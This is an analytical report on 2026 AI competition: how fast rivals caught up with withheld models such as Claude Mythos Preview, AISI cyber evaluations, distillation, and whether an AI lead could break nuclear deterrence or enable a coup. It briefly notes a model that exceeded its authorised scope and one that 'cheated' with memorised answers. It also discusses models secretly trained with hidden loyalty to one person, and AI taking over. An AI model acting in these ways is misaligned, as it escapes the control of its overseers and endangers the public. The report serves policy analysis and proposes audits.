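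Automated research would be widening the gap if the developer with the best internal model gained more speed with each generation than its rivals did, after accounting for differences in computation, and if those rivals fell more months behind. If all the developers sped up by similar factors within a few months of one another, and the lags stayed the same or shrank, that would support the view that rivals will stay close. Gains in speed could instead depend on research computation and have little to do with whose model is best, in which case money and chips would better predict who pulls ahead.

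Only a large difference in developers' rates of progress would show up quickly in their models' scores. If one developer gained 28 points a year and another 14, the gap would grow by 7 points in six months, more than the usual uncertainty in a model's score. If the second gained 24, the gap would grow by only 4 points in a year. METR estimates Anthropic's speed-up at between 1.5 and 2.8, so even if a similar study of OpenAI found a speed-up of 1.5, it would not establish that Anthropic was accelerating faster.

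Developers have little reason to provide the details. Anthropic redacted them to avoid helping competitors, and its competitors could give the same reason. But Anthropic did not redact METR's central figure, so a company can let an evaluator publish how much faster it has become without revealing how. McCandlish said the study illustrated why Anthropic wants outside evaluators embedded in the company. If other developers also embedded evaluators, the evaluators could agree on a common baseline and report this figure for each company after every new model.

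## How fast rivals catch up when the best systems are withheld

AI developers have stayed close to one another while selling their best models to almost anyone who would pay. If a developer withheld its best system, rivals might need much longer to catch up than past lags suggest. The main case so far is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 and offered only to selected organisations.

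### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic restricted the model largely because it was much better than earlier ones at writing exploits, programs that attack software through its flaws. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that they worried most about the model's ability to build complete attacks from the flaws it found.

Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that around 40 organisations had access to Mythos. They included the members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* lists Google as a member, so one of Anthropic's closest rivals could use the model, although using it would not reveal how Anthropic had trained it.

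Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, tried Mythos Preview on a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

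Anthropic had estimated that another company would need six to 18 months to release a model with similar hacking abilities. On 30 April, 23 days after the announcement, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed the same attack. Results for other models followed:

| Model | Who could use it | Result on The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, announced 7 April | Selected organisations | 3 of 10 attempts |
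| GPT-5.5, first result 30 April | The public, with limits on hacking | 2 of 10, revised to 3 of 10 in May |
| Newer version of Mythos Preview, reported in May | Selected organisations | 6 of 10 |
| GLM-5.2, released in June | Anyone (open weights) | 11 steps on average |
| Kimi K3, released 16 July | Anyone (open weights to follow) | 1 of 10, and 17 steps on average |

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports the May results, and *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports those for the two Chinese models. CAISI is AISI's American counterpart.

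Training a frontier model takes months, so OpenAI must have been working on GPT-5.5 in parallel with Mythos Preview rather than building it in response. The case is therefore good evidence that the two companies were already close when Anthropic began withholding Mythos Preview, but weak evidence about how quickly a rival could catch up.

The 23 days also don't measure the true lag, which depends on when each company first had a model at this level. Neither company has published that date. Anthropic had already tested Mythos Preview for about a month when it announced the model, and OpenAI presumably tested GPT-5.5 before releasing it.

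Ten attempts per model are also too few to rank the two. Even if the models were equally good, nine successes in 20 attempts would split six to three or more unevenly about 37 per cent of the time. The Decoder reports that on a separate set of expert-level hacking tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4 per cent and Mythos Preview 68.6 per cent, a difference within the margin of error.

Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was much better than GPT-5.5 at developing exploits, but that many of the benchmarks first used to compare them were too close to saturation to show this. Within weeks, OpenAI had nearly caught up on some hacking skills, but it was still well behind on exploit development, the skill that had led Anthropic to restrict its model.

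The Last Ones is also an easy target, because nobody defends the network and a model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. A rival could match Mythos Preview on this test and still do much worse against a well-defended company.

### The lag on cyber tasks

Open-weight developers started further behind, so they are a better test of catching up. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put two Chinese models four to seven months behind the closed frontier, down from a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, from the start-up Z.ai, matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. On simulated networks, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro was about five months behind on the short tasks and did worse on the networks.

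But Anthropic had been selling both of those Claude models, so Z.ai and DeepSeek could have learned from them. AISI warned that the result did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

Kimi K3, from Moonshot AI, came out 100 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and its one completed run suggests that it was catching up. However, it did badly on exploits when UK AISI and CAISI tested it on 41 flaws in the part of Google Chrome that runs web pages' code. The best models gained the ability to run any program on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 did not gain it on any.

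Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, announced on 14 August, came much closer. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports Anthropic's comparison on the same set of flaws, in which GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. By this measure, an open-weight developer had nearly matched a withheld model in a little over four months.

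OpenAI had probably caught up on exploits by then too. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 trailed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 on this benchmark in Z.ai's tests. If GLM-5.3 was about as good as Mythos Preview, GPT-5.6 Sol was probably at least as good. Combining two companies' tests is risky, but the result suggests that OpenAI needed at most about four months, which is still less than Anthropic's lowest estimate.

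GLM-5.3's score may partly reflect memory. Irregular, an AI security firm, gave the model open-source code containing planted flaws. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that code the model remembered from training contributed to about 80 per cent of the successful runs Irregular examined. Irregular has seen closed models do this too, so it is unclear how much this distorts the comparison with Mythos Preview.

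Estimates of GLM-5.3's overall lag on cyber tasks also differ. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology estimates it at about four months, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Epoch AI researcher Barry estimates a longer lag in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, using an index combining several hacking benchmarks.

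American developers block many hacking requests in their public models, so followers get less help with hacking than with most other skills. If Barry's estimate is right, this blocking may have added two or three months to the four-month average lag that Epoch AI found across all skills, but it may have added nothing if the American institute is right. Even Barry's longer lag could have another cause, because Epoch AI's average also covers earlier models.

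### Distance between internal and public systems

Public scores can hide a large lead if developers hold their models back for different lengths of time. Suppose one company keeps each model internal for six months and another for one month, and they release equally good models on the same day. The companies appear tied, but the first had its model five months earlier.

The systems withheld in 2026 differ in how much of a lead they could hide. Claude Mythos 5.2 hides very little, because Fable 5.2 is the same model with restrictions on risky requests. OpenAI limits GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers. PYMNTS reports that the model found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in Firefox during testing. It might be no more capable overall than OpenAI's public models, even though it can do things that ordinary customers can't get those models to do.

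The shelved GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of a gap between internal and public systems. Until OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, outsiders were comparing rivals with GPT-6 Astra, although OpenAI already had GPT-6.1. But GPT-6.1 tended to exceed its authorised scope, which would also make it less useful for automated research. A developer may therefore have a larger lead in capability than in safe use of its systems.

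OpenAI has also published mathematical results from a model it hasn't released. Rivals can study the proofs and train on them, but they can't use the model to produce more. The publication shows that OpenAI had this ability by that date, but not when it first had it, or whether Google or Anthropic had an equally good system.

Even when a model is public, outsiders may not learn about some of its abilities until months later. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated network with no planted attack route. With their safeguards against hacking switched off, both models took over the network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI published this on 1 December, almost three months after OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra.

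### Distillation

Withholding a model stops rivals from training their own models on its outputs (distillation) or paying to use it as a research tool. If the developer instead releases the model but blocks certain requests, rivals can still copy its other abilities. How much either policy would slow rivals depends on how much they now rely on access to the best models.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that Chinese developers rely heavily on distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. Anthropic accuses them of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models, and of using those models to speed up their own research. The paper cites a former ByteDance researcher who said that Chinese companies use distillation to avoid investing in their own data pipelines. OpenAI and Google have also condemned the practice.

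Anthropic estimates that American models are at least several months ahead. It thinks stopping distillation and tightening chip controls might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months.

The paper does not establish how much of that increase would come from stopping distillation. Anthropic also credits Chinese developers' success to talent, smuggled chips and rented data centres abroad, without measuring how much each contributes. Anthropic competes with these companies and is asking Congress to act against them. The former ByteDance researcher's account is useful because it comes from inside the Chinese industry, but it shows only that companies distil, not how far behind they would be if they stopped.

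Kimi K3's weakness at exploits might be a sign of distillation, as The Decoder suggests. A model trained on the outputs of American systems would learn less about exploits if those systems refused to write them. It is also possible that Moonshot put little effort into training for exploits.

GLM-5.3 makes it more plausible that training effort was what mattered. Axios reports that Z.ai had the model practise finding flaws in controlled environments. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes the company as saying that it kept GLM-5.2's base model and that every gain came from post-training, the training that follows once a model has its basic abilities. If so, Z.ai closed much of the gap without a new base model. But post-training can include training on answers from other companies' models, so Z.ai's description does not rule out distillation.

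### Theft, staff movement and independent discovery

A model can still be stolen when its developer withholds it, because the weights are on the developer's computers. Followers have lagged by several months, which suggests that they did not simply release stolen copies of the newest models. But a government that stole a model for its own use would have no reason to release it or enter it in public tests.

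AISI's Zero Energy test imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. The models had to gain administrative control of the research systems. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the median cost of a successful attack as $429 for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The newer model needed 15.4 hours and the older one 42.6.

Those prices don't mean anyone could steal a frontier model for $168. The simulated company had no security staff, AISI had turned off some of Windows' protections, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. A thief would also have to copy a very large file out of the network without being stopped.

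The owner of a withheld model can also use it for defence before anyone else has an equally good one. Anthropic reports that, with Mythos Preview, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. If a leader secures its own network in the same way, better hacking models might make it harder for followers to steal from it, though one overlooked flaw could be enough to let a thief in.

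**Staff also keep moving to rivals** when a developer withholds a model. Their effect on rivals' progress is hard to measure, because tests of a finished model can't show whether a recruit supplied an important idea. Someone who left Anthropic after the Mythos announcement is very unlikely to have influenced GPT-5.5, but could have influenced later models.

Independent discovery best explains why GPT-5.5 appeared so soon after Mythos Preview. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview on security tasks, and the model's hacking skill came from training in coding, reasoning and working autonomously. OpenAI was improving its own models in the same areas. Withholding Mythos Preview from customers therefore couldn't stop rivals from developing similar abilities through ordinary progress.

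The ability to do AI research may spread in the same way, because it also depends on coding, reasoning and long periods of autonomous work. Rivals might then automate their research soon after the leader does, even if the leader never sells its system. They would have more trouble catching up if the leader's system found an important method that nobody else was close to finding. The Mythos case is little help in estimating how long catching up would then take because, as far as outsiders know, it involved no such method.

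Anthropic also announced what Mythos Preview could do, so rivals learned that such a model was possible. If a developer kept even the existence of a system secret, rivals working on the same abilities anyway would lose little time, but those deciding which of several approaches to pursue might lose months.

### The commercial cost of withholding

Giving selected organisations access to Mythos Preview cost Anthropic little compared with its revenue. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic offered Glasswing members $100 million in credits and priced the model at $25 per million tokens (small pieces of text) sent to it and $125 per million tokens it produced. The credits equal about 0.6 per cent of Anthropic's revenue of roughly $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

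Lost sales could cost far more. If withholding its best model had cost Anthropic a tenth of its revenue that quarter, its loss would have grown from $567 million to about $2.3 billion, before counting any savings. Withholding would also have freed some of the computing power Anthropic uses to serve customers, which it could have used for research. Withholding therefore looks more attractive to a developer short of chips than to one short of money.

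Rivals can also win the customers a developer turns away. In the spring, the White House reportedly urged Anthropic not to give more organisations access to Mythos Preview. Axios reports that OpenAI was meanwhile signing up federal agencies, state and local governments and American allies for versions of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 with fewer restrictions on defensive hacking. These versions were less capable than Mythos Preview, and OpenAI offered them only to vetted users.

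Open-weight models compete with closed ones for the same work. Metz's *A hacking competition shows the power of China's approach to AI* describes how the security company Tenzai used Z.ai's models to win a three-month hacking contest. Lower prices may also attract customers. AISI estimated that one long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model also made less progress.

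A developer can reduce these losses by withholding only part of what its model can do, as Anthropic does with Fable 5.2. Anthropic keeps most of the revenue, but rivals can still learn from the abilities it releases. To slow rivals in automated research, a developer might have to withhold much of the coding ability that customers pay for.

Followers have started to withhold their best systems too. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 by two weeks for safety testing and gave it to selected partners first. Baptista and Chen compare the company's language about this to Anthropic's language about Project Glasswing. If followers stop releasing their weights, developers further behind will have less to copy, even if the companies at the front stay close to each other.

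### What would settle it

As with automated research, evaluators would need scores for each developer's internal models. A developer could let an evaluator test its models regularly and publish the dated results six months later, when they would be less useful to rivals. The tests would have to cover successive versions of the same model. A model's name and announcement date are not enough, because the newer version of Mythos Preview completed a second simulated network that the earlier version had failed to complete.

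These dates would show whether rivals take longer to match abilities that nobody has sold. If rivals matched them in about four months, the average lag on public models, access to the leader's systems would appear to matter little. If they took a year or more, today's short lags would poorly predict competition between developers that keep their best systems internal.

Zero Energy could be used to measure one such lag, because AISI plans to test other companies' models on it. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September with its advanced hacking abilities blocked. Counting from that date, the lag would be about four months if an open-weight model solved the network in early January 2027, or about seven if that happened in early April. Even then, the model's developer could have learned from Astra's general coding ability, which OpenAI sells.

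OpenAI's unreleased mathematics model is closer to a fully withheld system, but rivals can learn from its published proofs. To measure how fast rivals catch up without such help, a developer would have to keep a system entirely secret, have an evaluator record what it could do and when, and disclose the record only after a rival had reached the same level.

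## How large a lead would have to be to be decisive

A lead in AI gives its owner power over others only once the owner uses it to make or do something rivals can't resist. In 2026 the leading developers are weeks or months apart, and the best open-weight models are about four months behind. Whether such a short lead could be decisive depends on how long it takes to turn a better model into usable power and what rivals do in the meantime.

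### From a better model to power over others

To gain a military advantage from AI, a country would have to design new weapons or methods, produce them, deploy them with trained forces and then decide to use them. AI would probably speed up design the most. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), describes a scenario in which AI makes research on detecting submarines ten times as fast by 2030. By 2040 the field would have made a century's progress. Before the last of the US Navy's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines was first deployed, detection science would be 50 years beyond the level expected at the end of that submarine's life.

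The tenfold figure is only an illustration, and Pruet and colleagues say that nobody can yet project how much AI will speed up science.

Production is harder to speed up. In the Perry World House collection on the AGI race, the political scientist James Fearon argues that even if an AI had a brilliant idea for making drone swarms work, somebody would still have to build the factories, and the armed forces would have to make thousands of decisions about how to organise and use the swarms. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed, compares armed forces to a guest at a feast whose jaw is wired shut. He thinks AI's military impact depends mainly on how well they absorb it.

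Slow production does not by itself shorten a lead. Suppose two countries each need three years to turn a design into a working force, and one gets the design four months after the other. The leader's force will be ready four months before the follower's. But if the follower has better factories and needs only two years, its force will be ready eight months before the leader's. Fearon thinks the largest military gains may go to whichever country uses AI to make its arms industry far more efficient, which depends on politics and organisation as well as on AI.

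Three years of construction also give the follower time to find a cheaper response than copying the leader's system. The follower can see the leader's new factories and satellites, and it may be able to hide or protect its forces before the system is complete.

Some advantages from better AI don't require building new equipment. A country could use better AI to search the satellite images and intercepted signals it already collects, and its rivals might not notice. Better hacking could also take effect immediately. A lead of a few months is therefore more likely to matter in intelligence and hacking than in anything that requires a new fleet of ships or satellites.

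### Military precedents

Kokotajlo expressed his claim about 30-year military leads in Elo ratings, the chess rating system in which a player 400 points ahead wins about ten games in eleven. He thinks the strongest country was, on several occasions, at least 400 points ahead of the entire world of 30 years earlier. For example, iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and in a dogfight between aircraft built 30 years apart, the newer ones would be limited only by their supply of ammunition.

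A reader of his essay objected to the example of 1939 Germany defeating the world of 1910, because the German armies would have run out of fuel. Germany went to war in 1939 without large reserves of fuel or munitions, and it relied on trade, including with the Soviet Union. No country in 1910 could have supplied enough fuel and steel of the right quality, even if Germany had conquered it.

Kokotajlo replied that Germany would have taken western Europe before its economy collapsed, or would have reorganised its economy within a year or two. After hearing more about the supply problem, he conceded that the reader might be right.

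The objection also applies to AI. An army of AI-controlled drones would need advanced chips and spare parts, which it couldn't get by capturing a less advanced country's factories. The leader would need enough industry or stockpiles of its own to finish the war.

Kokotajlo's examples are better evidence about what a 30-year lead does than about how likely one is. As he says, several great powers were always near the front during the industrial era, and they kept one another in check.

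Technological superiority has also often failed to bring control. Mateusz, a writer at the research group Convergence Analysis, cites the American wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq as examples. He also cites the people of North Sentinel Island in the Bay of Bengal, who have violently resisted all attempts to establish contact despite having Stone Age technology.

The islanders remain independent partly because outsiders have little to gain from ruling them and don't want to kill them. A state that cared less about casualties could have overpowered them long ago. These cases are therefore good evidence that destroying a rival's forces would not be enough to govern its people, but weak evidence that a leader could not destroy those forces. So Mateusz distinguishes an advantage that is possible in theory from one a country could achieve in practice, soon enough and without unacceptable moral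 harm.

### The American nuclear monopoly

From 1945 until the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. Its arsenal was small for most of that time, growing from a handful of bombs in 1945 to about 50 at the end of 1948.

The United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan, which surrendered within days. Its nuclear monopoly gave it much less control over the Soviet Union, which tightened its hold on eastern Europe, blockaded West Berlin for almost a year and built its own bomb. The American bomb may have discouraged a Soviet attack on western Europe, but nobody knows whether the Soviets would have attacked without it.

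The United States did not use its nuclear monopoly to attack the Soviet Union. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that American leaders did not think the public would tolerate a surprise nuclear attack, and that they did not want to start another war or be seen as the aggressor. The small size of the American arsenal was presumably another reason for restraint, since a few dozen bombs might not have defeated so large a country.

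If progress were ten times as fast, a lead of less than five months would cover as much progress as the four years when only the United States had the bomb. But a five-month lead in AI could be more dangerous, because a country with better AI could use it to improve everything else, whereas owning the bomb did not help the United States invent its next weapons any faster. The United States may also have been unusually reluctant to start another world war so soon after the last one.

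### What nuclear deterrence protects

Nuclear weapons are the main reason to think that even a large lead in AI might not be decisive. A state has a second-strike capability if enough of its weapons would survive an attack to devastate the attacker. Winter-Levy and Lalwani describe three ways to take it away: destroying all the weapons at once, disabling the networks that carry the order to fire, or intercepting the surviving missiles.

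Submarines are the hardest weapons to find because they patrol tens of millions of square miles of ocean, seawater blocks radar, and they are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. AI could combine faint traces from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites to find them. The defender could jam the sensors or play recordings of submarines underwater. One submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing even one could be catastrophic.

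China and Russia also keep missiles on large trucks. AI is well suited to spotting these in satellite images and could greatly shrink the area an attacker would have to bomb. But the defender could hang netting over roads, build decoys or drive the trucks faster, none of which requires advanced AI.

A missile defence system may have to track and hit hundreds of missiles in under 30 minutes, and decoys are cheaper than interceptors. According to Winter-Levy, the United States is considering spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's long-range missiles but not Russia's.

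Winter-Levy thinks hacking is the most plausible way AI might help an attacker disable the command networks, and also the hardest to assess. Even a successful attack might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister that may instruct the commander to fire if the country has been destroyed. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand to retaliate automatically if its leaders were dead.

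An attacker also can't rehearse a first strike on its target. It can't practise sinking all of a rival's submarines, and testing malware on the real command network might look like the start of a war. The attacker would have to rely on simulations of systems that the rival keeps secret.

Rodriguez, the interviewer, uses the example of a first strike that is 95 per cent effective. If a rival had 300 missiles, 15 would survive such a strike. The figure could also mean an independent 95 per cent chance of destroying each target, in which case an attacker would have only a 60 per cent chance of sinking all of a rival's ten submarines at sea. To raise that to 95 per cent, it would need a 99.5 per cent chance against each submarine.

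The chances would not really be independent, because a decoy that fooled the attacker once might fool it every time. This makes success even harder to predict.

Experts disagree about whether a nearly complete first strike would be worth anything. Most academics think the attack would be pointless if a few of the rival's weapons survived. American policy has long followed another view, called damage limitation, which holds that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. On this view, if the side in the lead could destroy most of a rival's arsenal, its threats might be more credible even if it never attacked. How much damage is intolerable is a political judgement, so there is no fixed technical threshold at which deterrence fails.

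As long as retaliation remains possible, wealth and conventional forces give limited leverage. The United States and South Korea together have an economy about 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, but they can't make North Korea do what they want on issues it cares about. Fearon compares conflicts before nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually won, and conflicts between nuclear powers to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. The weaker side may bid higher because it has more at stake.

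A lead too small to dominate China or Russia might still be enough to conquer a country without the protection of its own nuclear weapons or a nuclear-armed ally.

### Whether AI could break deterrence

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that first strikes have been impractical mainly because of their cost. Pimpale thinks AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper to develop and build by the mid-2030s, even without better robots. A country with a large lead in AI could then afford several enormous projects at once, while its rivals still paid the old prices.

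Pimpale suggests two kinds of satellite for finding submarines. One uses radar to detect the wake of a moving submarine, and the other uses lasers that can reach about 200 metres below the surface in clear weather. The satellites would detect each submarine only briefly, so underwater drones would have to follow it once it was found. The radar satellites could also track missile trucks. Tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit would shoot down any missiles the rival still managed to launch.

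His argument about interceptors depends on what they cost relative to the missiles they stop. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, the defender will run out of money first. If the interceptor costs $100,000, the attacker will.

But that example needs interceptors to become a hundred times cheaper, and Pimpale predicts only a tenfold fall in cost. An interceptor would then cost as much as a missile, and the missile's owner could add cheap decoys.

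Even the tenfold fall in costs is a demanding assumption. Pimpale uses the accounts of two rocket companies, which spend 28 to 48 per cent of their money on research and development, 21 to 22 per cent on administration and sales, and the rest on making and launching rockets. If AI did all the research and administration for nothing, total costs would fall only two- to threefold. To reach tenfold, AI would also have to cut production costs by roughly two-thirds to four-fifths. Some of that is possible, because the price of a component often includes the cost of much research and testing. A device that measures which way a satellite is pointing can cost over $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand.

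A rival could also deliver nuclear weapons without missiles. Fearon suggests that it could smuggle small bombs into the leader's cities in advance. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can travel long distances by itself. If submarines became easy to detect in the oceans, countries could move their missile submarines to large lakes such as Lake Baikal, where an enemy navy can't follow.

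Some scientific limits might hold for any AI. Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, argues that combining all the sensor data needed for a complete first strike may be computationally impossible. Winter-Levy is not sure he would go that far. He and Lalwani admit that AI could find methods nobody has thought of, and that very rapid progress could change their conclusions.

Winter-Levy argues that the outcome depends on whether the leader gains new abilities faster than its rivals adapt. Such a gap existed during the Cold War, when the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines from the 1960s to the 1980s. Soviet submarines were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. The advantage lasted for years but never came close to making a complete first strike possible.

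In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that a developer would need a very large lead to undermine deterrence, perhaps one that gave it new kinds of weapons or let it make much better strategic decisions. They doubt that AI would soon allow a country to manufacture weapons fast enough, because robotics has progressed slowly.

A very large lead in capability may be short in time. If capability doubled every week, a three-month lag would be an enormous gap. The leader might then design, within weeks, a method for disabling a rival's arsenal that the rival could not even recognise. It would still need to carry out the plan before the rival caught up, so a method that needed only software would be far more dangerous than one that needed thousands of satellites.

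Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that such rapid progress would also make a developer more likely to lose control of its AI, and that a developer that has lost control has no decisive advantage, however powerful the system is.

### Companies and their governments

A company would be in a much weaker position than a state with the same lead. It has no army or nuclear weapons, and its government can tax it, regulate it, take it over or arrest its managers. It also depends on suppliers. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power, and a government could order the companies that design and make advanced chips to stop selling to them.

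Companies have research resources comparable to a state's. Pruet and colleagues estimate that private spending on developing advanced AI may exceed the military research budget of nearly every country. American private investment in AI was over $100 billion in 2024, while the Pentagon's budget for research, development and testing was about $140 billion in 2025. A company might therefore design a decisive weapon before any government did, but to build and use it, the company would need its government's help or have to keep a large industrial project secret.

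A company could make itself useful to its government instead of fighting it. If the armed forces came to depend on its AI, its managers might gain influence over decisions that elected leaders used to make. But that dependence would also give the government a reason to take control of the company, as it would with any essential weapons supplier.

### Seizing power at home

A small group could use AI to take over its own country without any lead over foreign rivals. A 2025 report on AI-enabled coups by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought examines this danger. Fearon, in the Perry World House collection, summarises their concern that the head of an AI project, a head of state or a military official could create an AI workforce loyal to one person. This workforce might control armies of robots and drones, and its loyalty might be hard to detect.

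People who attempt a coup normally need many others to cooperate. Soldiers can refuse to fire, and officials can disobey orders or warn the public. If AI systems did these jobs and obeyed a single person, that person would need far fewer human supporters.

People plotting to seize power in their own country might not need the world's best AI. Their advantage would depend on whether they controlled the systems their country relied on and whether their opponents had anything equally good. Suppose American and Chinese AI were equally capable, and the American armed forces used one company's model for everything from logistics to drones. Someone who had secretly trained that model to obey them would have a large advantage over other Americans, but none over China.

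Close competition between AI companies within a country could provide some protection against someone seizing power there, because courts, the legislature and the armed forces could use models from different companies, and one company's model could check another's. Merging all the companies into a government project would remove that safeguard unless the project gave several independent bodies control. A merger intended to keep a national lead could therefore make it easier to seize power at home.

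A coup would give its leaders control of one country, which is far short of world domination. But if that country also had a decisive lead over others, the coup's leaders would control that lead, without the usual restraints on using it.

### Whether anyone would use the advantage

A state might have a decisive advantage without knowing it. Fearon doubts that even a very advanced AI could reliably estimate a first strike's chance of success, because the strike would involve thousands of uncertain steps, with no real test data. Lalwani asks what a president would do if told that an AI had located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president might not believe it, or might believe it and still not risk a nuclear war.

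The reader who criticised Kokotajlo's German example expects something similar if AI progresses gradually. He thinks several projects might each have a chance to dominate the others, at different times or even at the same time, but not take it because none of them was sure.

Winter-Levy adds that leaders know what nuclear war would look like but can only guess what losing a race to AGI would be like. That favours caution, but a government convinced that losing would mean permanent subjection might risk nuclear war anyway, especially if it expected its own lead to last only a few months.

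Better weapons could also weaken the moral objection to a first strike. Pimpale thinks more accurate missiles would let attackers use much smaller warheads, with little or no fallout. An attack on nuclear forces might then kill tens of thousands of people instead of tens of millions, and leaders who would never have considered such an attack before might do so.

The leader could also get much of what it wanted without attacking. A rival that believed its weapons were vulnerable might give in to a threat. It might instead build more weapons, or prepare to launch them at the first warning, which would make an accidental war more likely. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the Perry World House collection, emphasises that such reactions depend on what leaders believe about AI. Fear of a rival's advantage could start a war even if the advantage did not exist.

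Kokotajlo thinks a project with well-behaved AI might use its advantage to help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised AGI projects, rather than to conquer. He worries more that the leading project's AI might itself take over, in which case restraint by presidents and the public would offer no protection.

### Comparing the routes to power

The leads below are rough judgements, since nobody has measured them.

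| Route | Lead it would probably need | Main obstacle | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroying a nuclear rival's arsenal | Years at today's pace; perhaps months if research and production both became much faster | The attacker must find every weapon and can't rehearse | Unclassified studies, and one Cold War case that fell well short |
| Disabling nuclear command by hacking | Possibly months, since there is little to build | Isolated and duplicated networks, and standing orders to retaliate | Mostly secret |
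| Intercepting the surviving missiles | Years, because the system is large and visible | Decoys and other ways to deliver a bomb | Cost estimates that depend on uncertain savings |
| Conquering a country with no nuclear protection | Anything from months to decades, depending on the countries' sizes | Supplies, allies and popular resistance | Many historical cases with mixed results |
| Outgrowing other economies | A head start of months, followed by about ten years of faster growth | Copying and trade | Simulations, including RAND's |
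| Seizing power at home | None over foreign rivals | Other people with equally good AI, and humans who refuse to cooperate | Scenarios and ordinary coups |

A lead of a few months at today's pace of progress looks too short to be decisive against a nuclear-armed state by any of the routes, except possibly hacking. That could change if research became many times faster but improvements to rivals' defences did not.

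### What would settle it

Governments could test parts of the argument on their own forces, although no experiment could establish that a first strike would work. A navy could give its best AI all the data that a foreign country might collect and ask it to find the navy's own submarines. The crews would use decoys and change their routes, and the test would continue for years as both sides improved. Deterrence would be in danger if the AI kept finding every submarine despite new countermeasures, but even a large lead would be less threatening if cheap countermeasures kept working.

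Command networks would need a similar test. Independent teams could use the newest AI to attack full-scale copies, including the backup systems and human operators. Governments would keep most of the results secret, so the public might learn only whether spending on new defences had suddenly increased.

More of the evidence on production could be public. Researchers could record when an AI produced a new military design, when a factory delivered the first working unit and when a trained force could use it. If those intervals stayed at several years while design times fell to weeks, industry would limit how quickly a lead in AI became military power. Pruet and colleagues also propose measuring how long a government would need to redirect its country's computing power to an emergency. A country with fewer chips could have the advantage if it could redirect them much faster.

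Developers could assess the danger of a coup by secretly training a test model to favour one person and asking independent auditors to identify that person. The auditors would need to succeed repeatedly, including against models trained to hide their loyalty. Governments could also publish rules on who may give orders to military AI and how many people must approve each order. If auditors usually missed the hidden loyalty, or if one official could command the whole system, a small group might be able to seize power even when no developer or country was ahead.
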